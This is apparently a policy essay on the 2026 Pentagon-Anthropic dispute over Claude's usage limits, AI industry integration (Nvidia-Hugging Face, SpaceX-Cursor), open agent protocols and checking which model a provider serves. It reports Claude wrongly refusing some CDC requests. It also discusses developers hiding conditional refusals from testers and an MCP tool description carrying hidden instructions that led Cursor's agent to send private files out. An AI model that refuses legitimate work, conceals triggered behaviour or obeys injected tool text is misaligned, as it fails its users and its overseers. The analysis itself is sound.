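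Most allies will not have a frontier developer soon, whatever they spend. Until they do, the rules for restricting access matter more to them than the number of companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. The government could have dealt with the danger it described by announcing a short restriction with stated reasons, an end date and an exemption for allied defenders. Allies would still have depended on the United States, but with less reason to regret it.

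## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In March 2026, the Pentagon tried to stop using Anthropic's products altogether and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Three months later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models.

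### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models with looser rules than the commercial version. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms included the two bans throughout.

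In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every contract the department uses to buy AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

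Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he argued that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that don't exist yet, and said the department had turned down his offer of joint research to make the weapons more reliable. He objected to surveillance because Anthropic believed AI could use information about Americans in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful only because the law was out of date.

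The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower and relied on two procurement laws. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it received one of the underlying determinations on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

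### Two courts, two answers

The two laws led to two lawsuits. The first, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. In an internal memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation.

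The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would have meant judges managing military procurement during a war.

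On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating how it works. He called such manipulation a "certainty" but accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

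The courts also disagreed about the department's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract clause had prompted the exclusion. The dates partly support that view, since Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the clause. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and a contract disagreement does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude. The refusal probably explains why the department wanted to stop buying from Anthropic, but anger at the company better explains why the February order was so broad.

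In late November, Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the broader measures, but the department could exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

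### What the department could not be sure of

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence did not support this. Once Anthropic gives the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see, alter or shut down the copy they run. The model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

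A more plausible worry is that Anthropic could train unwanted refusals into a model before delivering it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. But a refusal that is only annoying in an office could get people killed during a military operation.

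Testing can reduce this risk but not remove it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If the department tries 3,000 such requests, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. But that estimate applies to a real operation only if the test requests resemble the ones made there. A developer that wanted to hide a refusal could also make it depend on circumstances that testers were unlikely to try.

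Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have solved this problem. The government told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly change a model regardless of the contract. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A different supplier could hide a refusal just as easily, so switching would give the department a company it trusted more but no better way to check the models.

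### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores them for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the monitor cannot stop anything. The department could therefore have broken the ban on mass surveillance without Anthropic finding out.

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have had little practical effect on it, and its main objection must have been to letting a supplier set them. An unwritten intention gave Anthropic even less protection than a contract term, because officials could change their minds without breaking any agreement.

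A supplier without access can still ask how its model is used, but doing so made Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon worse. An executive reportedly asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael's memo still listed the questioning among the reasons for the designation. According to Steptoe's account of the appeals ruling, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive had raised a moral, legal or technical concern. Other suppliers may well conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

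### What can enforce a limit

The parties had several ways to make a limit effective, though whatever gave Anthropic more assurance tended to give the department less.

| Measure | What it gives the supplier | What it costs the military |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term or usage policy | Grounds to complain or stop supplying, if it learns of a breach | Possible disputes over what the term means |
| Refusals trained into the model | Some protection without seeing any prompts | Refusals of legitimate requests |
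| Filters and monitoring that the supplier controls | Records of use and a way to block it | Exposure of secrets, and a switch in someone else's hands |
| Supplier's staff on site | A chance to notice misuse and object | More people with access to secret work |

Contract terms are clear to the people who sign them, but a limit on "mass surveillance" leaves room for argument. It would cover searching everyone's messages but not one suspect's. The harder case is if officials combine commercial data on 50,000 people and call it an investigation. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would reasonably see it as having to ask permission, and Michael's memo described it as an "approval role" in operations.

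Trained refusals work even on a network the supplier cannot reach, but they depend only on what is in the request. A model might refuse to choose a target for an autonomous drone and still label thousands of images that someone else's software uses to choose one. Training the model to refuse more readily would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more analysts doing ordinary work.

On-site staff could understand the context better. But they would need security clearances, and secrecy law would stop them from telling the public, or uncleared executives at their own company, what they had seen. Like METR's team at Anthropic, they would also work there by invitation. They might be good at catching accidental misuse, but a department that deliberately broke a limit could deny them access.

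An official with legal access to the department's records, such as its inspector general, could do more by examining a sample of Claude Gov's prompts and risk scores and telling Anthropic only whether the department had kept to the terms. The company would learn no operational secrets and have no power to interrupt anything. It would still have to trust the inspector general, but that requires less faith than trusting the officials who use the model.

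### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said publicly that the agreement allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI later said it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff.

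OpenAI's limits look similar to Anthropic's, but the one on weapons depends on rules the department can change. The department updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Secretary has to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. Congress can then object to a change, but the department does not need its approval beforehand. If the department relaxed the directive, OpenAI's limit would relax with it, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same.

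OpenAI's cloud arrangement, if the department honours it, could give the company more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI's weaker wording may therefore be better enforced. Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked. On 5 March Anthropic published his apology for the memo, which he said he had written within hours of the announcements.

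Google and xAI also signed agreements with the department in 2025, with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Hegseth's January instruction covers any new AI contract with them. The instruction shows what the department would ask for, but not whether either company obtained its own limits.

### Does having more suppliers weaken a supplier's limits?

In principle, a government with several capable suppliers should be able to easily replace one that refuses to remove a limit on use. Suppose removing the limit is worth x to the Pentagon, and losing its current supplier would do it G worth of harm, including the work of switching and any drop in quality. The Pentagon should accept the limit if G is greater than x. With only one capable supplier, G might be 10 and x might be 4, so the Pentagon would accept the limit. If a close rival reduces G to 2, it would switch.

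The Pentagon needs only one supplier to agree to its terms. If each alternative supplier has an independent 80% chance of insisting on the same limit as Anthropic, the chance that at least one will drop it is 20% with one alternative, 49% with three and 87% with nine. The suppliers could prevent this by refusing together, but an agreement among competitors about what not to sell could expose them to the same antitrust claims as a joint slowdown. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

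The events of February fit this argument fairly well. The department found another supplier within hours, and Anthropic's refusal did not stop it from seeking "any lawful use" elsewhere. Anthropic could control what it agreed to sell, but not what the department did with other companies' models.

But replacing Claude took much longer than signing a contract with OpenAI. The department's technology chief gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, and Mondaq gives the final deadline as 30 September. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government also kept discussing uses for Mythos, and according to press reports in April, the National Security Agency was deploying it. For the military, the number of suppliers with a clearance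 and working software on classified networks matters more than the number of frontier developers. If other companies' vetting also takes 18 months, a new model that tops the public rankings will be little help to commanders this year.

When the government relies on a single supplier, the supplier can threaten to leave and the government can use the law to make it stay. Hegseth threatened both to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to exclude it as dangerous. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is a hazard. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because compulsion is useful if the department cannot replace Claude and exclusion is useful if it can. Even after choosing exclusion, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six-month transition.

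Competition therefore weakens a supplier's influence over government policy but may protect its freedom to refuse, since the government has less reason to compel a company it can replace. That protection failed in March because the government penalized Anthropic as well as replacing it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A penalty of that size also warns other suppliers, so the government can influence more companies by punishing one when there are more suppliers in the market.

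Anthropic could withstand the pressure because most of its customers are not military, and its share sale in November still broke records. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in, so even when there are many suppliers, few may be financially able to refuse.

### Who should decide

The department's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, and courts can review military actions, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to work out which software could be used for which lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied publicly that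 it did not want to take part in operational decisions and wanted only two general exceptions.

The accountability argument is strongest when Congress has considered a use and permitted it. It is weaker when a use is lawful only because no one has yet written a rule against it, or because the department has changed its own policy. Voters and judges also cannot easily hold officials to account for classified uses they never hear about. These are reasons for better oversight by Congress, but they do not establish that a private company should fill the gap. Anthropic's limits happen to protect civil liberties, but another supplier's limits might serve its owner's business interests or foreign policy views.

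A supplier doesn't need better judgement than the government to have the right to refuse. Companies decline work all the time, and someone who believes a product will kill the wrong people should not have to sell it. The argument about reliability also rests partly on expertise, since developers know a good deal about how their models fail. That argument should weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic could have made it more persuasive by naming the test results that would change its mind. The objection to mass surveillance does not weaken, because surveillance becomes more worrying as the models get better at it.

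These two principles are easier to reconcile than the dispute made them seem. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin's ruling left the department free to switch. A contract could have let either side end the arrangement, with a fixed transition period and a promise not to withdraw support during an operation. The department would have kept control over how it fights, and Anthropic over what it sells.

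The appeals ruling makes such a compromise harder. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the ruling treats a deliberate refusal as a possible supply-chain risk even without bad intent. Suppliers have a reason to stay silent about their models' limits, because the department could use what they disclose as evidence for excluding them. It may then not discover those limits until a model refuses an order. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, the department may get less of the advance information it needs to trust its suppliers' models.

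## Integrated companies and shared infrastructure: Hugging Face, Cursor and open protocols

When the Pentagon lost trust in Anthropic, it looked for another supplier. A company can also buy the business it depends on, or one that its rivals depend on. SpaceX completed such a purchase in August 2026, and Nvidia agreed to one in September. Both are vertical integration, in which one company owns successive layers such as chips, data centres, models and applications. Competitors can instead share open infrastructure, meaning models, repositories and protocols that all of them can use on equal terms without one owner's permission.

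### Two remedies for hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why companies often buy firms they could trade with instead. Some investments are worth much more with one partner than with any other. Once a company has made such an investment, its partner can demand better terms, because the company would lose most of the investment's value by leaving. Economists call this hold-up. A contract can limit it, but no contract can cover everything that might happen.

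Suppose a software company can spend 7 to build a coding tool around one developer's model. The tool would be worth 10 with that model and 2 with any other. Once the company has spent the money, the developer can threaten to withdraw its model, so the two bargain over the difference of 8. If they split it equally, the software company gets 2 plus 4, or 6, and loses 1. A company that expects this won't build the tool, even though it would be worth 3 more than it cost. A single owner of both businesses would compare 10 with 7 and build the tool.

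More generally, let V be the value of the investment with the chosen partner, V₀ its value with the next best one, and I its cost. An equal split gives the investor (V + V₀)/2, so investing pays if

V₀ ≥ 2I − V.

In the example, the tool would have to be worth at least 4 with another model. If a shared protocol made switching easy enough to raise V₀ to 8, the software company would get 9 and build the tool without a merger. Open infrastructure thus eases hold-up by giving the weaker side alternative partners, while integration solves it by putting both sides under one owner.

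Ownership helps outsiders much less. The buyer can read the code and records of the firm it bought, but customers and rivals may see less than before, because firms that used to sign contracts with each other now settle matters internally. The merged company may also gain a reason to shut out rivals that need what it sells. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's competition authority worried in 2024 that companies controlling critical inputs for AI "may restrict access to shield themselves from competition". The authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies, including Nvidia.

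### Nvidia's promise to Hugging Face's users

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it would buy Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had earlier refused $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor.

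In the announcement on Nvidia's blog, chief executive Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". He said developers would choose their own models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms, and would not need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. Hugging Face would also keep supporting open models "from every model builder". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke of an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", according to the German broadcaster DW.

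The part of the promise about models is fairly easy to believe. Open models need chips, so Nvidia gains when more people use them, no matter who made them. It has less reason to be neutral about hardware, because AMD, Google and other chip designers also rely on Hugging Face to test their products and reach developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites commenters who pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. That would not break Huang's promise, since nobody would have to use those chips.

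A rough calculation with invented figures shows why rivals might worry. If Hugging Face gave other companies' chips worse support, some organisations might switch to Nvidia and others might leave the site in protest. If each switch brought in $700,000 of profit and each departure cost $10,000, the policy would be profitable as long as more than one organisation switched for every 70 that left. But this calculation leaves out the damage to the site itself. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that the platform keeps its developers by staying neutral about chips (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026).

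Nvidia could keep the promise and still gain an advantage from what it learns. Axios notes that ownership would show Nvidia which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. A rival chip designer would give its main competitor early information about demand, and the announcement sets no limit on how Nvidia may use it. Employees may also become less neutral over time. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*, the price includes up to about $1 billion in equity to retain staff, who would benefit when Nvidia's shares rise.

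### Who could hold Nvidia to it

The promise has no time limit and names nobody who could enforce it. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a commentary by the technology company noze, points out that the commitments appear only in a blog post. Users would probably struggle to enforce them as a contract. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, and investors can sue if a company misled them, but a promise that Nvidia made sincerely in 2026 and abandoned in 2029 might not count as deception.

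Competition authorities could make the promise binding by making it a condition of the merger, with an independent trustee to monitor it. In October Reuters reported that the Justice Department had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). Such inquiries often end without a lawsuit. This one came alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and officials have also examined the company's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.

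The Indian Express expects scrutiny in Europe too. Hugging Face's European sales may be too small to require a review by the European Commission, but a member state can sometimes refer a smaller deal to it. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in 2024, and the Commission approved it without conditions.

Nvidia has promised neutrality before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, and said it would keep licensing them openly. Britain's competition authority doubted that promises about conduct would be enough, the FTC sued to stop the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022. Hugging Face has less power over its users than Arm had, because anyone can freely copy most of the models it hosts, unlike Arm's designs.

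Even a binding condition can fail. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. By then American export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling many of its chips in China, so Nvidia would have struggled to satisfy both governments.

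The purchase had not closed by mid-November, and the companies expected it to close in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Huang had resigned on 12 November. Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO* reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, after reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Delangue pledged to keep fighting for open-source AI. Nvidia's policy does not seem to have changed while Huang was away, but a permanent successor could have changed it without breaking any contract.

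For now, users' best protection is probably that they can leave and take the models they have downloaded with them. Hugging Face's software library fetches models from the company's own servers by default, as noze observes, but users can point it at another address by changing one setting. Storing 1,000 models of 500 gigabytes each takes 500 terabytes, which would cost about $10,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Sending those files to millions of people would cost much more, and a copy would lack the discussions and rankings that bring developers to the original, which they are also in the habit of using. But rivals could afford to keep a reserve copy of the most important models, and doing so would give Nvidia a reason to behave well.

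### Cursor's change of owner

The coding tool Cursor offers models from several competing developers. In April 2026 its maker, Anysphere, formed a partnership with SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer SpaceXAI. SpaceX got the option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or else pay it $10 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

Whatever the companies intended, these terms would have protected both from hold-up. The fixed price stopped Anysphere from asking for more once the partnership had made the company more valuable, and the $10 billion would have compensated Anysphere if SpaceX had walked away. SpaceX exercised its option in June. By July the partners had built a model together, Grok 4.5 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The purchase closed on 14 August.

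After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November, and would not supply any future models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Musk's admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

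OpenAI's contract also gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost that right. A clause meant to protect a supplier can therefore force it to cancel early, because it has to decide before the new owner has had much chance to build a record.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. His complaint was fair, since OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms and the two companies had worked together for almost four years. Truell also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

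OpenAI's worry was still reasonable, because Cursor is unusually well placed to copy a model. The accounts that Anthropic accused of distillation sent millions of requests, which left records. A coding tool's owner could instead save the answers its customers asked for. OpenAI would see only ordinary use and have little chance of noticing. The cutoff would have reduced this risk but not removed it, because users could still have connected OpenAI's models to Cursor with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

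Anthropic faced much the same risk but made the opposite choice. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic depends on SpaceX for some of its computing power and reportedly pays about $1.25 billion a month for it, so offending SpaceX could have been expensive. A split would also hurt SpaceX, which would lose that income and a popular model in its new coding tool.

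Williamson described arrangements like this as an exchange of hostages. Each side holds something the other values, which makes both less likely to cheat. The exchange can keep two companies cooperating even if neither can inspect the other. It doesn't protect a third company, and it works less well if one side comes to need the other much less.

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI also said it had improved its own safeguards.

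Neither company has explained what those protections are, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can now audit what Grok Build stores or whether SpaceX has only promised again not to train on the outputs. Audits would deal with the problem OpenAI described in August, but another promise would be roughly the kind of assurance it had called inadequate. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before its share sale, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep a popular supplier or to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

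The episode ended well for developers who use the tool, but it shows how quickly a purchase can change a neutral product's position. Truell's company had the same staff and software on 15 August as on 13 August, but its suppliers had to reassess it because someone else could now decide what it did with their models.

### What open protocols settle

A protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages, avoids some of these problems because it can work without an owner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. A program called a server offers access to something such as a calendar or a database. It sends the application a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, the application sends the request,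 and the server returns a result.

Connecting 20 applications directly to 500 tools could take 10,000 connectors, but a common protocol reduces this to about 520 pieces of software, one for each application and tool. A company that has built an MCP server for its database can also keep using it after changing models. This corresponds to the higher V₀ in the hold-up example, at least for the investment in the server.

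In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. A board representing member companies manages the foundation's money, while MCP's maintainers decide technical questions. This protects users better than Nvidia's promise does, because Anthropic no longer controls the project and others can copy and develop the published specification. Large members may still influence a standard by paying the engineers who work on it.

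Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The protocol lets AI agents from different companies delegate work to one another. An agent publishes a card describing its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's status and collect the result. Google shares control of the protocol with other large companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, through a steering committee.

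Neither protocol verifies that anyone is telling the truth. A travel company might advertise on its agent's card that the agent compares 40 airlines when it checks only the three that pay a commission. A2A lets a company sign its card cryptographically, but the signature proves only who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The agent itself also reports whether it has completed a task. A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal reasoning. This protects trade secrets but also hides much of the evidence a customer would need to check whether an agent is honest.

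MCP has a similar weakness, because the model relies on tool descriptions written by the server's operator. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs hid instructions in the description of a calculator tool. When it connected the tool to Cursor, the AI agent read private files from the user's computer and passed them to the server. Under MCP's specification, applications should not trust descriptions from unknown servers, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

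A tool's good record is not a reliable defence either. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an unofficial server for sending email had worked properly through 15 versions, but the sixteenth secretly copied every message to an outsider. A company that had tested an earlier version and updated automatically would have installed the bad one without noticing. Users can limit the damage by giving each tool only the permissions it needs and approving each update individually. These precautions help even when a tool is malicious, but they reduce the convenience that made the protocol attractive.

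### Google's chain from chips to applications

Google, by contrast, is the most integrated of these companies. It designs its TPU chips with Broadcom, installs them in its own data centres, trains Gemini on them, sells the model through its own cloud, and builds it into products such as Search, Android and Workspace. SpaceX owns data centres, a frontier developer and now a coding tool, but still runs largely on Nvidia's chips. Google also depends on other companies, above all TSMC.

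This chain protects Google from several kinds of hold-up. Its engineers can design a chip for a model that is two years away without worrying that an outside chip company will raise the price. No outside cloud provider can see how much capacity Google DeepMind uses or cut it off. If someone finds a flaw in Gemini, Google can change the model, the cloud service and the applications without negotiating with anyone.

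But integrated companies are harder for rivals to check, because fewer outsiders can see how they use their computing capacity. Anthropic's cloud suppliers know how much capacity it rents, whereas Google can move chips from Search to a training run without any other company having a record of it. In Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, the top of the 90% interval is about 2.5 times the bottom for Google and 2.7 times for Meta, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI, which rents most of its capacity. Integration alone doesn't hide a company's capacity, though. The ratio for SpaceXAI, which is also integrated, is only 1.3, perhaps because it has a few huge sites that are easy to observe.

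Google also controls things its rivals need, including the chips and cloud sales Anthropic depends on. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app. The order limits one way of shutting out rivals, though Google can still build Gemini into its own products.

Selling to competitors gives an integrated company a financial reason to treat them well, but the strength of that reason depends on the contract. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, a deal worth about $6.3 billion, according to OODA Loop. After the first three months, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so only about $450 million of future payments is secure at any time. A three-year contract without that exit would make each side's promise much more credible, but it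 would also tie a start-up to one supplier in a market where prices and chips change quickly.

### Whether either can replace the other

The table compares what integration and open infrastructure do for each trust problem. The last two rows are the ones that neither solves.

| Trust problem | Integration | Open infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| A partner demands better terms after the other has invested | Solved inside the company | Partly solved, because switching is easier |
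| A partner copies outputs or leaks secrets | Mostly solved inside the company | Not solved |
| An owner favours its own products | More likely | Mostly solved for protocols, but not for a repository with an interested owner |
| A customer cannot afford to leave | Often worse | Partly solved |
| A tool or agent misdescribes what it does | Solved only for the owner's own tools | Not solved |
| A developer conceals dangerous test results | Not solved | Not solved |
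| A developer secretly breaks a promise to slow down | Not solved, and sometimes harder to detect | Not solved |

The strongest argument for integration is that it makes responsibility clearer. When an agent built from one company's model, another's tools and a third's cloud does something harmful, each company can blame the others, and none may have the complete record. A single owner can monitor the whole chain and knows it will be blamed. An integrated company can also make large, specialised investments that separate companies might not risk. For a customer that already trusts Google, buying everything from Google may well be safer than assembling a system from ten companies it knows little about.

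That argument depends on trusting the owner, and integration gives customers no new reason to do so. The case for open infrastructure is stronger here because customers can leave, new companies can enter without permission, and outsiders can examine the code and models they use. These advantages do not depend on the goodwill of Huang, Musk or anyone else. Open weights also help researchers find faults that a developer missed, although the weights do not reveal everything that happened in training.

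Integrated companies and open protocols cannot replace each other. An integrated company still has to deal with customers, rivals and governments, which is where open protocols are most useful. Users of an open protocol still need somebody to train the models, pay for the servers and accept responsibility for failures. Google combines the two approaches, since it owns most of its chain and also started A2A so that its agents could work with other companies' agents.

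How much openness can achieve depends on how many good models there are. MCP makes it easy to connect a database to another model, but if only one developer sells a certain capability, the alternative is worth little and V₀ stays low. With three close competitors, MCP gives customers real bargaining power, provided that the tools between customers and models stay neutral. Purchases such as Cursor's could undermine that neutrality, which makes them more worrying than their effect on any single market share would suggest.

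Wide dispersion has the opposite difficulty. If a job passes through 20 independent agents and each has a 99% chance of being honest, the chance that all 20 are honest is about 82%. With 50 agents, it falls to about 61%. Customers would have many alternatives to a dishonest agent, but they would first have to identify it.

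## How a customer can check which model a provider runs

Each agent in such a chain usually depends on a model running on someone else's computers, and the agent's owner may not know which model that is. The provider could be running a cheaper model than the one it sold, or keeping a copy of the customer's data.

Substitution can be profitable and hard to notice. If the advertised model costs a provider 10 cents per request and a substitute costs 2 cents, switching one request in ten cuts the provider's costs by 8%, and no single answer would reveal it. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated model, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that some substitutions have innocent motives, such as moving requests off an overloaded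 system. But the customer doesn't get what it paid for, and a business that tested the full model may find that a quantised copy fails on different requests.

### Testing an endpoint against published weights

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could rarely give their own size or precision, and that a hidden instruction to identify as Meta's Llama made identification much less accurate.

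Statistical tests compare many answers from two sources. A model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer proves little, but a few hundred can show whether the sources behave alike. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared a provider's endpoint, the address where it offers a model, with the same model's published weights running on a computer the tester controls.

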